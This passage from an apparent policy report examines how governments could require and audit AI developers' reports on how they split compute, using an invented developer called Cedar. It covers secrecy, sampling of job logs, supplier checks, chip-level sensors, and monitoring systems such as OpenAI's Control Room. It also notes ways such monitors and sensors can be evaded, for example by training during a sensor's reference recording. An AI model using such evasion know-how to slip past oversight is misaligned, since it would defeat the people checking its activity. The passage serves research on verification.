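The same page would list the synthetic data Cedar bought, its internal inference broken down by model, and the chips that cloud companies use to run Cedar's models for their own customers. Once a year, Cedar would also report its spending on compute, the number and pay of its researchers, and how much compute its current methods need to match a fixed older model.

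### Commercial secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of these figures from competitors, suppliers and foreign governments, all of whom could read a published report. Competitors who saw a sharp rise in final training would know months before release that a new model was coming, and the size of the rise would hint at how capable it might be. Details of experiments could reveal that a company had changed its research strategy. A supplier that knew a customer had no spare chips could charge it more.

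A report on the split would reveal more than company accounts, such as Anthropic's securities filing, do. The government can limit the loss of secrecy by keeping full reports confidential, publishing ranges instead of exact figures, and delaying publication.

Developers already use bands to report the amount of text in the summaries of training material they publish using the European Commission's template. Those bands are very broad, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and a report on compute would need narrower ones. If Cedar published shares of total compute in ten-point bands, the share for making models would fall from 30–40% to 20–30%, and the share for research and internal use would rise from 20–30% to 30–40%. Readers would see the direction of the change, but not that the hours spent on experiments had nearly tripled. Bands can also exaggerate small changes, since a share that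 rises from 29% to 31% moves up a band.

Delaying disclosure protects figures for final training better than figures for research. Once a model is on sale, competitors can test it, so the size of its training run is less sensitive. A research strategy may stay valuable for longer. But a long delay would defeat the purpose of an early warning, so it should apply only to publication, not to the government's copy.

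### The burden on developers

Developers could produce most of the report without building a new measuring system, because operators of large clusters already keep job logs. The systems that serve customers usually have separate records, so developers would have to combine the two.

Most of the new work would be labelling jobs by purpose. A developer could add a compulsory field to the form that staff and agents use to submit a job, with the team's usual purpose as the default. To save effort, it could classify small jobs by team as long as they made up less than 5% of its total compute. For Cedar, that exemption would cover up to 59 million hours, so the rule should also stop a developer from splitting a large experiment into thousands of small jobs.

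Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what this reporting would cost. Setting up the labels would probably take more work than filing each report. A relative threshold would exempt small developers. Requiring developers to count hours rather than operations for every job would also greatly reduce the work, because utilisation often goes unmeasured, as Pedersen and colleagues found at Nvidia.

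Preparing different reports for several governments could be more work for developers than preparing a single report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and agrees with him. California could then require developers to report the split even if Congress didn't, but New York and Illinois could each choose their own categories. A common form, which the accord's signatories could draft themselves, would prevent most of the duplication.

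### False precision and managed numbers

Publishing the errors next to the figures lets readers check whether a change is larger than the errors can explain. Cedar's ratio of experiments to final training in 2027 is 2.75, but with the stated errors it could be from 2.2 to 3.3. If the same errors apply to the restated 2026 figures, that year's ratio was between 1.1 and 1.6. The ranges don't overlap, so the stated errors can't explain the whole increase. If the ratio had risen only from 1.3 to 1.6, the government shouldn't have drawn any conclusion from it.

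Companies may also try to influence the figures once governments monitor them. A developer that expected questions about its experiments could label some of them as evaluation, or change how it uses its compute. AI Futures Project describes how a company required to serve customers with most of its compute might pay an outside firm to generate synthetic data or reinforcement learning attempts and return the graded results. The company could also train on records of its customers' conversations, or generate a large stock of data before the rule took effect.

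AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. A reporting duty can be milder and only require developers to list the AI-generated data they buy and the customer data they train on. For safety research, AI Futures Project would have companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions, so that no one has to judge the purpose of the research. A company that tried to use this compute to improve its products would then share the benefits with its competitors. The drawback is that staff might avoid using their best models and code in safety research, because publication would reveal them.

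Developers will be more tempted to distort a figure when it has greater consequences. If an experiment share above 50% automatically triggered a limit, they would have a strong reason to report 49%. If it only led the government to ask for an explanation and look at other evidence, they would gain much less by distorting the figure. The first few years of reports should therefore have no automatic consequences, except penalties for filing late or giving false figures.

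### Publication or confidential filing

The main argument for publishing the figures is that outsiders can check and use them. Researchers comparing published estimates can spot inconsistencies that a small government office might miss, such as the two figures for MiniMax's R&D compute. Economists could use the split to estimate how easily research labour replaces experiment compute. Publication would also make it harder for a government to ignore a warning, or to conceal one because it wanted its own companies to stay ahead.

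Publication could also make the underlying problem worse. If a quarterly report showed that one company had doubled its research agents, its rivals might hurry to do the same. Developers that expect publication will choose the least revealing definitions they can defend, whereas a regulator bound to secrecy can ask for more detail.

The full report should probably go only to a regulator, with a simpler version published a year later. The public version could give each company's total compute and the share for each main group of uses, rounded to the nearest five percentage points. By then, most of the models behind the figures would have been released or abandoned.

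The regulator could publish combined figures for all filers sooner. SB 53 is a partial model. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report on safety incidents that combines the companies' information and leaves out their names. Combining figures protects companies less when there are few of them. With six filers, any one of them could subtract its own hours from the total and learn the combined hours of the other five. If one of those five were much larger than the rest, the remainder would be close to that company's own figure. The regulator should withhold any combined figure that depends mostly on one company.

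The form, the definitions and the list of filers can be public from the start. This would let outsiders criticise the categories before companies had built their systems around them. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) makes a similar demand about the June 2026 order, urging President Trump in September to release the framework for reviewing frontier models and to develop it openly.

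## How a government could check the figures

The figures from Cedar, the invented developer in the sample report, could be wrong in two ways. Cedar could leave out some of its chips, which would make the total of 1,180 million H100-equivalent hours too low, or it could count every chip but put some of the hours in the wrong category. Lifland (2026) makes the same distinction in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, saying that auditors need to know both whether the compute they can see follows the declared allocation and whether the developer has compute they can't see. Suppliers, buildings and electricity meters provide good evidence about the total, but checking how the hours were split between categories mostly requires the developer's own records.

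### Checking the total

Somebody has to sell the chips, install them, power them and, in most cases, rent them out. An inspector can estimate the number of chips at each of these stages and see whether the estimates agree. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI using only public information and press reports, starting from the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025:

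1. Start with 1,900 megawatts, and allow 50 either way for rounding.
2. Work out which equipment the figure covers. Epoch AI thought there was a 90% chance that it meant only servers and other computing equipment. If it also includes cooling and other building loads, the computing equipment gets less, and the figure has to come down by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After a further allowance for errors in OpenAI's own number, the estimate was 1,950 megawatts (90% interval: 1,441 to 2,291).
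3. Estimate the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's additions each year matched Nvidia's sales, with a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters for installation.
4. Divide the power for each type of chip by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server and network. This is about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a GB200.
5. Convert to H100 equivalents, counting each GB200 as 2.53.

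The result was 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Epoch AI then made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the spending rate at the end of 2025 by the price of chip time gave 1.64 million, within 6% of the estimate from power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were much further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

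An outside estimate like this would catch only large omissions. If OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents and declared 1.3 million, the declared figure would leave out a quarter of its compute and still fall inside the interval. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the mix of chips. With 1.9 gigawatts, a company could run about 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. A government could get the mix from invoices and delivery records, which list the chips by type.

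A government can use electricity bills to check a single site. Suppose Cedar declares 60,000 H100s at a site where cooling and other loads add 30% to the power of the computing equipment. At full load, the site should draw about 113 megawatts. If the meter shows 170 megawatts, the building must contain other equipment. A reading of 80 megawatts would be much weaker evidence that the declaration was wrong, since some of the chips might have been idle.

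If a developer's chip purchases exceed its declared capacity, some of the chips may not be installed yet. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were operating if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two.

### Suppliers, foreign sites and rented chips

Most large developers get compute from several companies. By 2026, OpenAI was renting mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic had added CoreWeave and SpaceX to its main suppliers, Amazon and Google. An auditor therefore has to build the total from parts. Cedar's might look like this:

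| Source | Million H100-equivalent hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First cloud company | 620 | Invoices, and written confirmation from the supplier |
| Second cloud company | 310 | Invoices, and written confirmation from the supplier |
| Cedar's own chips | 265 | Purchase records, serial numbers, electricity bills |
| Leased site abroad | 95 | Lease, supplier's confirmation, site visit |
| Chips that Cedar rents to another developer | −110 | Contract, and the tenant's own report |
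| **Total** | **1,180** | |

The foreign site is only 8% of the total, but Cedar's final training runs used 120 million hours, so leaving the site out could hide a run nearly as large. A government usually can't send inspectors abroad without the host country's agreement. It could still make the developer produce the lease and payment records, and ask the supplier to confirm them.

The site would also be hard to hide physically. Cedar's 95 million hours equal about 43,000 H100s running all quarter, which need over 60 megawatts. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* makes the general point that large-scale AI development is detectable because it often takes thousands of chips in data centres with high power consumption. Smaller sites are harder to detect. A site with one percent of Cedar's compute would need about 8 megawatts and would be indistinguishable from an ordinary data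 centre.

Chips that one developer rents to another can be missing from both developers' reports or counted in both. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. In one quarter, that comes to about 660 million H100-equivalent hours, more than half of Cedar's total. The government can check such deals by comparing the two reports, since the hours xAI deducts should equal the hours Anthropic adds.

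A government could also check a developer's figures against its suppliers' totals. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would need about 1.2 gigawatts. If these chips accounted for half of Anthropic's estimated 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic was using 58% of them. A share above 100% would have meant that some of the inputs were wrong, but Epoch AI found 58% plausible because Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for the chips.

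OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, so other companies hold independent records of nearly all their compute. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory share their parent companies' chips with other products, so the auditor has to start with the whole group's chips and check how many went to each use. Otherwise, a company could reduce its reported AI compute by assigning some of it to another department.

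Even a complete list of a developer's chips can miss some of the compute used for its research. Lifland points out that a company might use another company's publicly available model for its own AI research. The model would run on the other company's chips, and that company would report the compute as external inference. An auditor should therefore also examine the developer's purchases of AI services.

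### Following a job through the records

Once the total is right, the auditor can turn to the job log. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose what it should contain. Each entry has the chip type, the chip-hours and the time, along with details that depend on the kind of work:

- **Research and development:** the owner, the code and datasets, any jobs or agents it started, and the agent that started it, if there was one.
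- **Running models for customers or staff:** the account or access key, the model, the number of tokens, and usually the text. For customers, the entry also says whether the developer later trained on the output. For staff, it lists any research jobs launched.
- **Monitoring:** the owner, the model and the jobs it was checking.

The links between jobs are especially useful because they let the auditor trace work to its source. If an agent launches 500 experiments overnight, the auditor can trace them to the agent and then to the team that set it to work. Some customers' contracts forbid the developer from keeping their text, so for those customers the auditor can see only the account, the model and the token count.

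Job tags can be wrong by accident, for example because someone left the team's default in place. The scheduling software's log may also be incomplete. Nvidia's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) explains that tracking what runs under common tools such as Slurm and Kubeflow requires more than the platform's recorded configuration. An auditor should therefore compare the log with activity counters on the chips. If the counters show work when the log lists no job, the log has a gap.

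Suppose the auditor picks a Cedar job with the tag "evaluation" that held 2,000 H100s for four days, or 192,000 chip-hours. The trace could go like this:

1. **Chips.** The counters confirm that 2,000 chips were busy for the whole period.
2. **Code.** An evaluation only runs a model, but this program also changed the model's weights during the first three days.
3. **Outputs.** The job saved the new weights. No later job loaded them, so they didn't contribute to a released model.
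4. **Staff.** The engineer who submitted the job explains that it was a trial of a new training method, with a test at the end. A colleague, in a separate interview, gives the same account.

The auditor moves 144,000 chip-hours from evaluation to experiments. The auditor can tell from the code alone that the evaluation tag is wrong, but needs the outputs to tell whether the work was an experiment or part of a final training run.

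The company shouldn't be able to change the log after learning which jobs the auditor has chosen. It could give the auditor a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code computed from the log that would be different if any entry were changed. The auditor would choose which jobs to check later, and confirm that the log still matches the hash.

### Central control and its gaps

OpenAI already runs something close to a central inventory. Its *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a system that connects every inference workload in the company's research infrastructure, including data processing and the sampling used for training and evaluation. OpenAI built the system to be able to stop a model within 35 seconds. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model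 checks the job's permission when the job requests output. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all such requests.

A design in which a model won't run without a valid job number would suit an auditor well, because nobody could use the model for long without appearing on the list. With a spreadsheet, a company can forget to add a job. Control Room shows that a large developer can track research jobs centrally, although OpenAI built it for safety and not to measure its compute split. The company would still need to record each job's purpose, because a job number doesn't show whether the job was an experiment or synthetic data generation.

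Control Room's coverage is also incomplete. According to Ifeng, it includes all research jobs on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. Customer services run on a separate system. OpenAI's description concerns inference, so pretraining, in which the model doesn't generate text, may need another record. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards. An auditor would have to combine records from all three and check that no job was missing.

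OpenAI's safety monitoring is a good reason for a government to check which runs are covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring now covers all inference with the company's Astra model, but previously covered only the highest-risk runs. An outsider who knew that OpenAI monitored Astra might have assumed that every run was already covered. The monitoring also covers all training and evaluations with tools for models above a certain level.

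OpenAI's monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored, but OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total compute went to monitoring. If Cedar had a similar system and used 10 million hours for monitoring, the monitored inference should come to about 50 million hours. An auditor could compare that with the inference in Cedar's log and ask Cedar to explain any difference.

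### How many jobs to trace

An auditor can't trace every job by hand, so they have to take a sample. Giving each job the same chance of selection would be a mistake, because a few jobs use most of the compute. Suppose a log lists 10,000 jobs, and one mislabeled training run accounts for 5% of the chip-hours. An equal-chance sample of 59 jobs would include that run less than 1% of the time.

The auditor should instead draw chip-hours at random and examine the job that each one belongs to. If a share p of all chip-hours has the wrong label, each draw misses the problem with probability 1 − p. For n independent draws:

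probability of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 59, the probability of missing every error is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. The sample therefore finds at least one with 95% probability. Smaller errors take more draws:

| Share of chip-hours with the wrong label | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one | Equivalent for Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 118 million hours |
| 5% | 59 | 59 million hours |
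| 2% | 149 | 24 million hours |
| 1% | 299 | 12 million hours |

The formula doesn't depend on the developer's size, so 59 draws are also enough for a company ten times as large as Cedar.

But an error of 5% of the total can be very large for one category. If Cedar had recorded 59 million hours of final training as experiments, its true ratio of experiments to final training would be 271 to 179, or 1.5, instead of the reported 2.75. The ratio a year earlier was 1.3, so almost all of the apparent shift towards research would come from the error, and a check of 59 draws would have a 5% chance of missing that error. With an error of 1%, the true ratio would still be 2.4, so about 300 draws is more sensible for Cedar than 59.

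If tracing a job takes two people one day, tracing 299 separate jobs would keep about ten people busy for a quarter. The actual work would be less, because large jobs would be drawn repeatedly but need tracing only once. For example, about 30 of the draws would fall on Cedar's final training runs, which might be just two or three jobs.

It also helps to check most closely where errors would do the most damage. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects from the research that the developer says doesn't improve its models' capabilities, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. In their example, this research takes 4% of all compute. If the developer had wrongly put 1% of its total compute in this category, a quarter of the category would be wrong, and a sample of 30 would almost certainly include some of the misclassified work.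 A sample of 30 from the whole log would include some only 26% of the time.

An auditor needs far more draws to measure how much of the log is wrong than to find one error. Suppose three of 59 draws have the wrong label. The best estimate is that 5% of Cedar's hours are mislabeled, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%, or from 13 million to 167 million hours. The auditor would need about 1,800 draws to narrow the interval to one percentage point either way. Even if all 59 labels were correct, the true error could still be almost 5%.

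The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of them, finding a 5% error with the same confidence takes 119 draws instead of 59.

Compute is hardest to classify when the facts are clear but people disagree about its purpose. A team might use 10 million chip-hours to make a model better at following safety instructions, and the result may also be more useful to customers. Inspecting the code further won't settle whether this was safety work or part of the final run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want definitions that companies can't escape by describing their work differently, and that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply. Because they aim to limit research that makes models more capable, they would rather count too much work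 as capabilities research than too little.

Putting every doubtful job into one category would distort the trend in a report meant to describe the split. A better approach is to have two auditors classify each sampled job separately and to publish how often they disagree. If they disagree on 24 of 299 draws, the purpose of about 8% of Cedar's compute, or 95 million hours, is in dispute. Drawing more jobs would give a more precise estimate of that share but wouldn't reduce it.

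### What cloud companies can see

A cloud company can learn something about a developer's work without reading its code. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate for a moment, exchange results and then start the next step together, often for weeks. Inference follows customer demand, which rises and falls during the day, and each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips. CoreWeave advertises that its management software monitors chips, network and servers, and looks for sudden changes in how long chips take to exchange results. It collects this information to keep its clusters working, but similar data could help to identify large training runs.

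The signs are less clear for other work. Reinforcement learning combines training with a lot of inference, and a small experiment may look like a small product. The provider also sees only the chips it supplies, and it may invest in the developer or compete with it. The provider's records are most useful for contradicting a developer's report. If Cedar says that a cluster served customers all month, but the network data show 20,000 chips working in step for three weeks, Cedar would need to explain the discrepancy.

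Inference for customers, for staff and for synthetic data looks almost identical from outside, because in all three cases the chips load the same model, read some text and generate tokens. The uses differ in who made the request and what happens to the output. Timing offers a few hints, but a steady overnight load could be synthetic data, a customer's batch of documents or a researcher's agents. The developer can also process requests from a customer and an employee on one chip at the same time.

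Customer records are therefore better evidence than chip activity. Cedar reported 420 million hours for serving customers. If each H100 equivalent generates 500 tokens a second on average, customers should have received about 756 trillion tokens. Suppose billing records and free users' accounts show a total of only 600 trillion. Those records would leave about 87 million hours unexplained, nearly as many as Cedar reported for internal inference. The chips might have been slower than expected, so the auditor would measure the speed of a few of them before drawing a conclusion.

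### Evidence from the chips themselves

Much of the work on chip-based verification began with Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Under that proposal, chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a detailed record of each training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check whether the fingerprints matched the record. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large cluster without their knowledge.

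Researchers have since developed several ways to get similar evidence without full access to a company's models. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed the main candidates. With recomputation, an inspector repeats part of a job on trusted chips and compares the results. With confidential computing, a chip provides a signed statement of which program it loaded. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a calculation followed certain rules. It doesn't reveal the data, but producing it takes a lot of extra computation.

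A government could also use sensors outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to measure the current flowing into a chip, which works without the operator's cooperation. Kimpson trained a statistical model only on recordings of permitted work (idling and inference), so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, the model detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

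These results are impressive, but they come from a small test of 23.4 hours. The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, sensors on 1,000 chips would give inspectors over 100 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the true rate reliably. The method also depends on the operator making the reference recording honestly. When the operator ran training during the recording, the system could later miss hidden training without any sign that something was wrong.

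The bigger limitation for checking the compute split is that current measurements can distinguish training from inference, but not one kind of inference from another. Similarly, recomputation and signed statements can show that a certain model generated certain tokens, but not whether the tokens were for a customer or a training set.

David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for this aren't ready to deploy today. The overview is about international treaties, under which one country has to detect cheating by another that may be determined to hide it. A government checking companies under its own laws can demand documents and question staff, so it doesn't have to wait for these tools.

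### Interviews and whistleblowers

Some mislabelling leaves no trace in the records because everyone involved used the same wrong label, but staff may still know what a job was really for. Auditors should be able to choose whom they interview, including engineers who run the clusters but don't work on the models, and to speak to them without managers present. People may remember a project's purpose but have little idea how many chip-hours it used, so interviews are best combined with the log.

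Whistleblowers can also reveal chips or projects that an auditor didn't know to ask about. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. As long as no law requires companies to disclose their compute figures, that protection might not cover an employee who reports a false one. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first put the disclosure in the safety framework they publish under SB 53, then move it as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. A law requiring the split should directly protect people who report false figures, including contractors and cloud companies' staff.

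| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' invoices and confirmations | How many chips a developer rented, and when | What the chips were doing | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' monitoring data | Whether a large training run took place | Whom inference served | Data exist, but the method needs testing |
| Customer records | Whether customers received the declared inference | What staff did with other inference | Usable now |
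| Electrical sensors | Whether a chip was training or running a model | Whom inference served | Small laboratory test |
| Recomputation and signed chip records | Which calculation took place | Why it took place | Mostly research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Purpose, and the existence of hidden work | How much compute it used | Usable now, with uneven legal protection |

### Reasons to mislabel

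A developer may want to understate how much research it does, for example if a high figure might bring tighter rules, or overstate its safety work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in accounting can create loopholes, and look for standards that are harder to game but don't discourage companies from reducing risks.

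Dean and Larsen list dishonest executives and groups of staff who hide work from their own leaders as risks to accurate reporting. They also expect companies to gradually come to favour whatever makes their figures look good. If thousands of staff each resolve doubtful cases in the company's favour, the total can be badly wrong even though nobody told a clear lie.

Auditors can detect deliberate mislabelling by checking whether the errors mostly go in one direction. Honest mistakes should go both ways and partly cancel out. Suppose an auditor finds six jobs where final training was labelled as experiments or the reverse. If mistakes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time.

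Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure isn't robust enough if companies are under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. In a blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they aren't very confident in any given detail. For Cedar, 6% would be 71 million hours. With an error of that size, a government could still tell that research and internal use grew from 155 to 450 million hours, but it couldn't be sure of a 40-million-hour item such as teacher models.

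### Financial audits and emissions reports as models

Financial auditors already do much of what a compute audit needs. They ask banks to confirm balances, test samples of transactions weighted by value, and judge whether errors are large enough to mislead a reader. They also check classifications, such as whether a cost belongs under research or sales. Where the rules leave room for judgement, auditors mainly check that the company's choice is reasonable and consistent from year to year. The same standard would be realistic for the compute split.

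Emissions accounting is a better model for checking the total. In the EU's emissions trading system, most plant operators calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel they burn instead of measuring them directly. They multiply the amount of each fuel by a standard factor, much as a government would multiply chip-hours by a conversion rate. Accredited verifiers then check the annual report against fuel invoices and meters. They treat errors above 5% of reported emissions as material, or 2% for the largest emitters.

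Compute auditors would constantly have to judge what compute was used for, whereas emissions verifiers rarely have to judge purpose because a tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same whatever the plant was making. A government could reasonably set a strict limit for errors in the total, perhaps 2%, and a looser one for each category until auditors have more experience.

### Who could carry out the audits

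A good team would include accountants, a statistician, engineers who have run large training jobs, and someone who knows how data centres work, because no single profession has all the necessary skills. Accountants can reconcile invoices and design samples, but few can read training code. Researchers at organisations such as METR understand the models but have less practice with contracts and supplier records. Large accounting firms could hire the engineers, or a government could form its own inspectorate and bring in specialists.

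A government could start with the outside auditors that six companies must hire under the White House accord, although their task is to check safety controls. California may provide others. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

Keeping auditors independent is a practical problem as well as a legal one. Stan describes a METR investigation that used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, on credits OpenAI paid for. A compute auditor would probably need AI too, to sort through millions of log entries. A developer that supplies the model might influence the audit or learn which entries the auditor is examining. The regulator could charge a fee to all developers that have to report, and use the money to pay auditors and cover their AI costs.

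Companies have recently given outsiders quite deep access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access like its own employees have, and it cannot veto what they publish, according to *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026), which cites TechCrunch. Because this access is voluntary, the company can choose who receives it and can end it.

Auditors of the compute split don't have to copy model weights or take code off the premises, and they can read customers' text only where contracts allow it. They do need to search the complete job log, open the code and outputs of any job they sample, contact suppliers directly and visit sites at short notice. The company shouldn't know in advance which jobs they will sample. Dean and Larsen would have each disclosure list the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, along with an estimated error rate.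 It should also list any records the company refused to show and how many chip-hours those records cover.
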